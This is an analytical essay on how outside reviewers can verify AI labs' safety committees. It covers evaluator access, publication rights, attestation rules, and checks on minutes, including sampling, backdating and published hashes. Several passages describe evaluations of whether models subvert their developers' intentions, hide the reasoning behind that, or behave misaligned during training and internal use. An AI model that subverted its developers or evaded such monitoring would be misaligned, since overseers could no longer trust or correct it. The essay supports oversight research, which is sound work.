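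Even a distinguished reviewer can be shown very little. Homewood and colleagues divide the possible evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Their "minimalist" review uses only structural information, such as organisation charts and the company's public documents, which could confirm that a committee exists but not that it met. Their more ambitious version adds staff interviews and procedural information, such as internal reports. A reviewer who wants to check a committee's work should ask for at least this much, and specifically request the committee's decision records.

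### Who pays

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company, which is doing the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. By that standard the joint group is a problem, though Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic.

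METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although labs give it model access and free usage, according to its *Featured Research*. METR says it can afford this because donors have committed about $71 million over six months. Few other reviewers could do the same. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still depends on the lab for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a related pressure in their work on the Hugging Face attack. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions for the report. Other reviewers probably feel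 the same pressure, though few disclose it.

A lab can pay a reviewer without necessarily disqualifying it. Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, but in the United States a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, and the law bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services. A lab could copy both rules. At OpenAI, the SSC would be the natural committee to appoint a reviewer, but it is one of the bodies under review. The Foundation's full board would be a somewhat better choice, although it includes the SSC's members.

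### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-level access system that Anthropic is building. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions. Those at the top level have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

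METR has more access than any other evaluator. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices.

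"Practices" could well include how Anthropic makes decisions under its safety framework. But committee and board papers do not appear in the public descriptions of what METR will receive, and employee-level access doesn't necessarily include them. An ordinary member of a risk team usually can't open the board's minutes, but can probably see the reports the team sent to senior management, when it sent them, and the questions that came back. METR may therefore be able to establish what Anthropic's decision-makers received, but not what they did with it.

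If Anthropic still leaves its main decisions to two officers, METR should ask specifically for their written determinations, because a reviewer's computer permissions may not cover the chief executive's files.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest level of access, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August 2026 risk report. Faculty's work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Neither assignment, as described, includes checking whether anyone at Anthropic followed a decision-making procedure.

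### Privileged papers and closed meetings

Anthropic doesn't give METR customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The exclusion of architecture is the most flexible. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architecture details after internal approval if the stakes justify it.

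Legal privilege is the exclusion most likely to affect a check on a committee. A company lawyer may attend the meeting, advise on whether a release is lawful and write the minutes. Anthropic could then reasonably withhold the legal advice, but it would have a much weaker case for withholding the meeting's date, the attendees' names or a business decision recorded in the same document. The reviewer should get the lab to agree in advance to black out legal advice instead of withholding the whole record, and to list anything it does withhold, with the date, author and recipients.

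The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements do not appear to give anyone a right to attend committee meetings. Anthropic likens its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records and routinely read the minutes of its board and committees.

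If a reviewer has to choose, access to a year of old records is more useful than a seat at the next meeting. Attending would let the reviewer see whether members had read the papers and whether they challenged the staff, but people behave differently when watched, and a good meeting in November is little evidence of how the committee handled a release in June. A lab may also find records easier to share, because it can remove sensitive technical details first.

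### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it would give these assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which it described as a commitment to independent assessments of its "safety controls".

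The initial assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
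- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may also have an unusual commercial relationship with OpenAI, since thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

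Transluce, which is assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, comes closest to the SAG's work. Its first assignment lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to begin a second, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results "inform model release decisions", which fairly describes the SAG's role. If the second assignment goes ahead, Transluce should ask for the SAG's decision record on at least one recent model and check whether the test results reached the group before it made a recommendation.

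Otherwise, thezvi is right that the pilots don't address whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but they could help indirectly. If Apollo found that a model had tried to subvert its developers during internal use, a later reviewer could ask whether OpenAI's staff had told the SAG about it. Such independent findings are useful because a reviewer who reads only the committee's papers can't see what staff left out.

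| Arrangement | Agreed subject | Publication | Committee records and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions | Not mentioned; may fall under "practices" |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Outside the subject |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's rights | Not mentioned |
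| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion by models | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information | Outside the subject |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Outside the subject |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Nothing about internal-only models | Possible in the 2027 follow-on |
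| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Outside the subject |

Critics also say the pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

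The lack of Slack access would be a particular problem for anyone checking on the SAG, which may do much of its work in writing. Without the group's messages, a reviewer might find no evidence of a thorough review even if one took place.

### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement lets it publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees only if Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal signed statement that a fact is true). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

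If an employee tells a reviewer working under these terms that the SAG never looked at a particular model, the reviewer can't publish the claim on that person's word, but can look for proof elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule is defensible because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company has a legitimate interest in correcting their errors. An attestation is also more useful than a casual remark because it commits the company, and a false one might breach SB 53.

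The rule works badly when the lab also holds all the independent proof. A reviewer can check an engineer's claim about a model by rerunning a test, but checking a claim about a committee meeting would require calendars, messages and decision records, which the current pilots don't appear to cover. OpenAI could decline to attest, and the reviewer could then publish only the fact that it had declined.

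How much readers learn from a refusal depends on how specifically the reviewer can report it. "OpenAI declined to attest that the SAG reviewed this model before release" would be important information, while "OpenAI declined one request for an attestation" would be close to useless. Apollo's published terms leave some doubt about which of these statements Apollo could print, so a reviewer should secure the right to publish the exact question. The agreement should also set a deadline for the answer and require a signature from someone with first-hand knowledge, such as the SAG's chair.

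OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI says assessors can also ask to add people. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report quietly that a committee review never happened is unlikely to do so through Apollo if Apollo must first notify OpenAI.

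### The dismissed employees' letter

Staff may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

The apparent reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately in connection with outside work on safety, according to thezvi, who takes no position on whether OpenAI was justified. Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press and said they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation. They also said Wang had accidentally opened an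 executive's sensitive email, through access she had asked IT to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. The letter comes from people with an interest in clearing their names, and OpenAI may have information it can't release about former staff. Whichever side is right, employees who have watched a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

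A reviewer should ask the lab to send everyone who might be involved a written notice that names the reviewer, lists the subjects staff can discuss and promises that nobody will suffer for answering honestly. An unwritten understanding with a friendly manager isn't enough, because the manager may leave or the company may later change its mind about what was acceptable.

The letter also offers outsiders an unusually simple way to find out how a committee handles a serious safety complaint. The three addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, urging OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators. A reviewer with access to either committee's files could ask when members received it, whether they discussed it and what they decided. OpenAI's framework may not oblige them to respond, so a lack of discussion wouldn't necessarily be a breach.

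### Control of publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both labs were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that the evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

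Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

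Evidence that labs have wanted this kind of control goes beyond Reuters' anonymous sources. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a lab's confidential information without the lab's consent. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

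The evaluators' open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic partly meet the first request. Anthropic can't veto a report, and its redactions have to fit narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Apollo's terms at OpenAI restrict redactions less. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work.

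The labs' worries about leaks are reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe someone who learned of a weakness through a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. They suggest logging which files a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room and dividing access among the review team. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and METR's team at Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

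Committee records should be easier to protect than model weights or source code. The reviewer can read them on the lab's computer, with technical details blacked out, and needs to publish very little from them. Competitors will rarely benefit from knowing the date of a decision, the names or roles of those who took part, or whether they acted before release. The main exception is an unannounced product, where the lab could ask the reviewer to wait until after the launch.

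### Settling disputes during the review

Even a cooperative lab may supply incomplete records. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data and reported them. They praised the access they eventually got. If they had agreed to a fixed two days, they might have had to publish without those transcripts.

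A review of committee records needs similar room to expand. The agreement should let the reviewer ask for more time if something is missing, and require the lab to explain each gap in writing by a set date. If the reviewer and the lab's liaison can't agree, the reviewer should be able to take the request to independent directors. In a review of OpenAI's SAG, those directors could be the SSC, which can demand reports from the company. In a review of the SSC itself, they would have to be other members of the Foundation's board.

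Disputes over redactions are harder to resolve because the reviewer can't fully explain the objection without revealing what the lab wants to hide. The main remedy in METR's arrangement with Anthropic is publicity, which works only if readers and journalists pay attention. A neutral person whom both sides trust, such as a retired judge, could read the disputed passage and decide whether it fits an agreed category for redaction. Labs may resist giving an outsider the final decision, but could accept a published, nonbinding opinion.

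The reviewer also needs the right to resign publicly. Otherwise, the lab can keep citing a review that it has made worthless by refusing the reviewer's requests. The press usually covers an appointment long before any report appears, so the public may go on believing that someone is checking the committee.

### The compliance reviews Anthropic and G42 promised

Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to commissioning third-party reviews of their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Such a review would come much closer to verifying a decision-making procedure than any of the embedded arrangements above.

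Neither company appears to have published such a review since, or named a reviewer who carried one out. It isn't clear whether the reviews took place privately, never happened or are still to come. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since making the promise, so the commitment may have changed or disappeared. The promises are therefore unverified, but not necessarily broken. Promising to commission a review doesn't commit a company to publishing it, and Homewood and colleagues list "no disclosure" as one of the options.

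Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, on subjects such as sabotage by models and automated AI research. These reviews examine the risks and Anthropic's reasoning about them, so they don't substitute for the missing review. None has a title suggesting that METR checked whether the company had followed its framework's procedures.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report is a useful precedent for negotiating access. METR received an unredacted version of the report, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also shared a draft review of the report by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. A lab that can show an outsider its own staff's criticism of a risk report should also be able to show a signed and dated decision based on that report.

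Anyone dealing with Anthropic or G42 should first ask whether the promised review took place, who did it, which period it covered and whether the company will share the result. Both companies volunteered these commitments, so they can't easily dismiss the questions as hostile.

### A model scope clause

A general right to examine "safety practices" would let the lab argue later that it doesn't cover committee papers, so the clause below names them. A reviewer who has to compromise could first give up attending meetings, and then access to some of the older messages. The dates of decisions and the right to report a refusal are worth holding out for, because without them the reviewer may be unable to publish any finding about the committee.

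> For every release, threshold finding or other event between [date] and [date] that required Committee review under the Framework, the Lab will give the Reviewer the decision record, the papers members received, and the invitations, attendance lists and messages that show when and how members considered the matter. The Reviewer will compile the list of events from sources outside the Committee's files. The Reviewer may privately interview Committee members and the staff who prepared their papers, and the Lab will not penalise anyone for answering. The Reviewer may observe Committee meetings during the review, except while members receive legal advice. If a record does not exist, the Lab will confirm this in a signed statement within ten working days. If the Lab withholds a record, it will state the record's date, author and recipients, and the reason for withholding it, within the same period.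 The Reviewer decides what to publish. The Lab may redact only customer data, privileged advice, and technical or security details that could cause serious harm. It may not redact whether a decision record exists, the record's date, or whether the Committee acted before the event. The Reviewer may publish any objection to a redaction and a list of the requests the Lab refused.

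## Checking that the meetings took place

A reviewer who has obtained a committee's files still has to decide how far to trust them, because the lab wrote most of them and may have known that an outsider would ask to see them. Minutes that record a meeting on 3 June are a claim by the lab, like a blog post but more specific. The reviewer needs to check the minutes against records made by other people or by machines, and find out whether the committee missed any meeting it should have held.

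### The records a meeting leaves

Before a meeting, someone sends a notice or a calendar invitation, and staff circulate papers. During an online meeting, the software usually logs when each person joined and left. Afterwards, someone writes minutes and a decision record, and people start acting on the result by telling the launch team the result, requesting another test or asking for a missing figure.

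Auditors of company accounts also have to judge records that the company wrote itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets rules for this in *AS 1105*. The standard doesn't govern reviews of AI labs, but its reasoning applies to them. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. A company's own electronic records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, such as preventing ordinary staff from editing a log.

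The table applies these principles to a committee's records, starting with the records that are hardest to fabricate. This order is a judgement and could differ depending on a lab's systems.

| Record | What someone would have to do to invent it later | Weakness even if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up messages | Plant messages and replies in several accounts, consistent with the work that followed | May mention a decision without showing that a meeting produced it |
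| Papers sent beforehand | Put copies in each member's mailbox or alter the file-sharing log, using only results available by that date | Members may not have opened them |
| Attendance log from call software | Get an administrator to alter the log, or edit an exported copy | Someone may have joined and done other work |
| Calendar entries | Add a past entry to each member's calendar | The meeting may not have gone ahead |
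| Notice | Forge one email and its copies | Shows only a plan to meet |
| Decision record | Write one document, and explain why the launch team never received it | One person may have decided alone |
| Minutes | Write one document | The author may have left things out |

An attendance list typed into the minutes is no stronger as evidence than the minutes. Copies held outside the lab deserve more weight than their place in the table suggests. For example, both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation should have copies of the SSC's papers, though one administrator may control both copies if the two share an email system. An invitation sent to a director's email address at another employer would be better evidence, especially if the director forwards it directly to the reviewer.

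Sometimes the lab supplies an outside company's record, such as a spreadsheet downloaded from its video-call provider. PCAOB (2025) describes a new rule for this kind of evidence in audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must learn where the audited company got the information and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls meant to prevent changes. A reviewer could do something similar by watching an administrator export the call log.

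Under the PCAOB standard, getting more of the same type of evidence cannot compensate for its poor quality, so a dozen sets of weak minutes by one author may prove little more than one set.

Labs have their own reasons to keep good records. Strine (2024), a former chief justice of Delaware, urges companies to write minutes promptly and reliably, because courts have found good minutes reassuring. When companies kept poor minutes, stockholders also obtained emails, texts and managers' documents.

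### The Delve allegations

Minutes come last in the table because someone can write them without holding a meeting. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, which customers could accept without changes. The writer also alleged that Delve's sales staff had said only its competitors asked customers to hold board meetings.

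DeepDelver also analysed several hundred draft audit reports that Delve had exposed through a public spreadsheet. Of the 494 reports on SOC 2, a widely used US framework for data security audits, 493 contained the same passage about security software. For 259 of them, the auditor was supposed to test whether controls had worked over a period of time. All 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time.

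Delve denies the allegations. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, said in April that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign. They said the posts mixed fabrication with material taken out of context, and that policy templates were standard across the industry. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve also said it would make clear that its templates for board meeting notes "are designed to be starting points only". Kaushik apologised for growing too fast and offered customers free re-audits. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by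 MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Despite the denial, the two sides agree on some facts. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik acknowledged that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. Delve also acknowledges that it had templates for board notes, so the dispute is over whether it expected customers to hold a meeting before using them. The repeated text is strong evidence of a shared template, but it can't show whether a particular company's board met. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate. This makes the account somewhat more credible, because people rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves, but it also means the account comes from someone whose company was willing to mislead its customers.

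Although the allegations don't concern an AI lab's safety committee, they give a reviewer a reason to read all of a committee's minutes side by side. Standard opening and closing lines are normal, but if the account of the discussion also repeats from one meeting to the next, the reviewer should look for details that a template couldn't supply, such as a late arrival, a figure from a test report or a task given to a named person. The reviewer should then check those details against other sources.

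### From the minutes to other records

The PCAOB standard distinguishes the claim that a recorded event occurred from the claim that the records are complete. To test the first claim, the reviewer starts with the minutes and looks for independent evidence that each meeting took place.

Suppose an invented lab's minutes say that five members of its safety committee met by video call at 2 p.m. on 3 June. They discussed the third version of a report on a model's capabilities, asked for one more biology test, and approved a release for 10 June if the model passed. The reviewer could check this in five steps:

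1. Compare the attendance list with the call software's log.
2. Find out when staff finished the third version of the report, and whether members opened it before the call.
3. Look for the request for a biology test in the testing team's messages, and for the result.
4. Check that the release came after that result.
5. Read the minutes of the next meeting to see whether members approved the minutes of this one.

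The third step is probably the most convincing because the testing team kept its messages in order to get a test done and had no need to prove that a committee had met.

Small differences between the call log and the minutes are normal. A member may have joined from a colleague's laptop, or the secretary may have rounded the start time. But if the log shows a call with two people and the minutes list five, the reviewer has to find out why and ask whether the same secretary's other minutes are also wrong. A very short call also matters, though more for judging whether the committee deliberated.

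If members reviewed the report by commenting on a shared document, there will be no call log, so the reviewer should check the document's edit history instead and report that a review took place without a meeting. Board committees can also decide without meeting. Directors of a Delaware corporation, for instance, can act by unanimous written consent, which is valid but doesn't show that anyone met to discuss the decision. Good minutes show whether members met or decided without meeting. Minutes from a biosafety committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025), for example, record that members received a voting poll, and that seven approved and nobody opposed or abstained.

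### From trigger events to the minutes

To test whether the records are complete, the reviewer lists the trigger events (releases and other events after which the framework requires the committee to act) and looks for a decision record for each. This completeness test can reveal missed meetings, which a review of the minutes can't. Helen Toner's check on the Deployment Safety Board's approvals was a small test of this kind.

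The list of events that should have led to a meeting has to come from outside the committee's files, because a release that skipped review is likely to be missing from them. An outsider can use release announcements, the technical reports that accompany models, changes to the list of models sold to developers, and the reports that California's SB 53 requires. A reviewer with access to the lab's internal records can add deployment logs, the launch calendar, records of large training runs, and the list of models available to staff.

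Internal use is the hardest part to cover because the SAG itself decides the unclear cases. The reviewer should therefore include borderline systems on the list and look for a record that the SAG considered each one and decided it didn't need a review. Otherwise the lab could explain any gap afterwards by saying the system wasn't covered.

Before anyone opens the committee's files, the reviewer and the lab should agree on what counts as an event that triggers a review. A new model clearly counts, but a small update to an old one may not, and if they decide later, they may be tempted to pick whichever answer makes the results look better. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a set of controls and checking whether the company has implemented each one. For the SAG, one control might read: "Before Leadership approves a covered deployment, the SAG reviews its Capabilities Report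 and records a recommendation." The trigger is then a covered deployment, and the evidence is a dated recommendation that names the model.

For every event on the list, the reviewer looks for a record that identifies the right model and predates the release. Even a thorough review doesn't satisfy a promise to review first if it was completed two days after launch. One record can cover two releases if it names both. The reviewer should send the lab a list of any events without such a record and ask it to supply the records or explain why no review was necessary.

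### Why a sample of four is not enough

Suppose the same invented lab released 12 models in a year and has minutes for nine reviews. The reviewer checks all nine sets against call logs and messages and finds them genuine. A report based only on that test would give the committee a perfect score, even though three of the 12 releases had no review.

Starting from the releases solves this only if the reviewer looks at enough of them. Suppose the reviewer picks four of the 12 at random. The chance that the first pick is one of the nine reviewed releases is 9/12. If it is, eight of the remaining 11 had a review, so the chance for the second pick is 8/11, and so on. The chance of missing all three unreviewed releases is

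9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9 = 0.25, or about 25%.

The reviewer would therefore have about a one in four chance of finding nothing wrong. The odds are worse if the lab skipped only one or two reviews:

| Releases examined, out of 12 | Chance of missing the gap if 1 had no review | If 2 had none | If 3 had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 42% | 25% |
| 6 | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 8 | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% | 0% |
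| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer should examine all 12 of the year's releases. One skipped review may be the most important fact about the year, especially if it concerned the most capable model, and a random sample of ten would miss it one time in six. Checking the other two adds little work. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor might examine every item when, for example, there are only a few large ones.

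If a lab makes hundreds of minor updates, the reviewer could examine every major release and a random sample of the rest. It would also make sense to check suspicious cases, such as a launch that the lab suddenly brought forward. But under the standard, auditors can't project results from hand-picked items to the rest. For example, if two of five rushed launches had no review, the reviewer couldn't conclude that the lab skipped 40% of all its reviews.

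### Backdated and fabricated records

Secretaries often finish minutes days after a meeting, so a late document isn't necessarily suspicious. Minutes written in October about a June meeting are weak evidence, but they are honest if they are dated October rather than backdated to June.

A file's metadata includes the dates it was created and last changed. These dates can expose careless backdating, but they are weak evidence that minutes are genuine, because they usually come from the computer's clock, copying a file can reset them, and free software can change them. If nine sets of minutes all have creation dates from a single afternoon just after the lab agreed to a review, the reviewer should ask why. The lab may have moved its files to a new system that day, in which case the old system or a backup should still have the originals.

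Ordinary users can't normally edit server logs, but administrators sometimes can, so the reviewer should ask who had that power and whether the lab keeps a second copy elsewhere. For shared documents, the version history shows who changed what and when. An exported PDF generally leaves this out, so it's worth asking for access to the original.

The text of the minutes can also reveal a false date. Minutes dated June shouldn't contain results from a test that staff ran in July, a product name the lab chose in August, or a job title a member received in September.

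Under the PCAOB standard, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must change or extend their work when a document may not be authentic. Reviewers of a safety committee don't need that expertise either, and could hire a forensic examiner if they doubt a particular file.

Interviews help most when the reviewer questions people separately and before showing them the minutes. Asking whether the meeting took place is less useful than asking about details the minutes are unlikely to mention, such as who was late, who presented the test results, and what the interviewee had to do afterwards. The reviewer can compare the answers with each other and with the call log. The assistant who arranged the meeting and the analyst who prepared the papers may be better witnesses than the chair, because they have less at stake.

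People forget routine meetings, and honest witnesses often disagree about details. A reviewer should worry more if five members describe a meeting in the same unusual phrases, or if none of them can remember a meeting that supposedly delayed a major release. Even consistent answers aren't enough on their own. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just by questioning a company's staff.

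### Timestamps and published hashes

A lab can make its records much harder to backdate by publishing a hash of each record when the record is made. The hash commits the lab to the record's contents without revealing them.

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

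A safety committee could use one as follows:

1. The secretary saves the final decision record, *m*.
2. The secretary generates a long random string, *r*, puts it in front of the record and calculates *h* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).
3. The lab publishes *h* where it can't later change it, such as in a newspaper notice, and keeps *r* and *m* private.
4. Months later, the lab gives *r* and *m* to the reviewer.
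5. The reviewer repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published *h*.

If the two match, the record existed in exactly that form when the lab published the hash, because changing even a comma would produce a different hash. The random string *r* stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Decision records can be short and predictable, so without it a competitor could hash thousands of likely versions ("approved, 3 June", "rejected, 3 June") until one matched.

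A trusted timestamp also shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the lab doesn't have to publish the record's hash. The lab sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs both. The service never receives the record. The reviewer has to trust that the service's clock is accurate and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

Neither method shows that the record is true. A lab could write minutes for a meeting that never happened and publish their hash, and the hashes would still match. A hash also shows only that the text existed by the date the hash was published. This is still useful if the lab publishes the hash before it releases the model, because the lab then can't have written the approval after outsiders began to ask questions.

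A dishonest lab could also publish one hash for an approval and another for a refusal, then reveal whichever record suited it. To prevent this, the lab could keep a public, numbered list with one hash for each trigger event, and let the reviewer inspect the record behind every entry. The list would also help with the completeness test, because a release without an entry would be easy to spot.

The reviewer needs the whole file to calculate its hash, so a redacted copy can't be checked against the published hash. If part of the record contains legal advice, the lab can split the record into sections, add a different random string to each and hash them separately. It then joins those hashes, hashes the result and publishes only this final hash. Later it can give the reviewer the section with the date and attendance, along with that section's random string and the hashes of the other sections.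 The reviewer can then recalculate the final hash without reading the legal advice.

No major lab appears to publish hashes of its safety committee's records, although doing so would take very little effort. If the SSC had published a hash of each of the two delay requests that Kolter described in court, a reviewer shown those requests today could confirm that nobody had written or altered them after the hashes were published.

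### What happened when outsiders asked biosafety committees for minutes

Outsiders have asked safety committees for their minutes before. Since 1976, scientists at institutions funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have generally needed a local biosafety committee's approval before altering an organism's DNA, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). In 2004 Edward Hammond, an activist with the Sunshine Project, which opposed biological weapons, asked 390 of these committees for their minutes.

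Committees at NIH-funded institutions had to make their records available to the public, so Hammond could send each of them the same request and judge the response. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reports that fewer than 5% of the committees surveyed provided an "adequate" level of public oversight. It gives the number of committees as 439, possibly because Hammond contacted more after his first letters.

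Hammond complained to NIH about committees that he thought had broken the rules. The committees and the NIH office investigating his complaints replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that were broad and open to several readings, according to GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). NIH issued two memos in 2004 to clarify what it expected. One was probably *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), which answered questions about how to prepare minutes and who could see them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, others objected that disclosure could conflict with privacy and proprietary rights.

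Hammond judged committees by how they answered his request, so one that met every month but kept its minutes secret would have done badly. His survey shows that most committees weren't open enough by his standard, but it doesn't establish that 95% of them failed to meet. The universities' defence is only partly convincing, because unclear guidelines could explain why a committee blacked out too much but would be a poor excuse for having no minutes at all.

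The Sunshine Project tried again in 2006. It gave committees about six weeks to reply and said it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any that didn't (Sunshine Project, 2006). Committees had some reason to take the threat seriously because institutions could lose their funding for this research if they broke NIH's guidelines, as NIH had reminded them.

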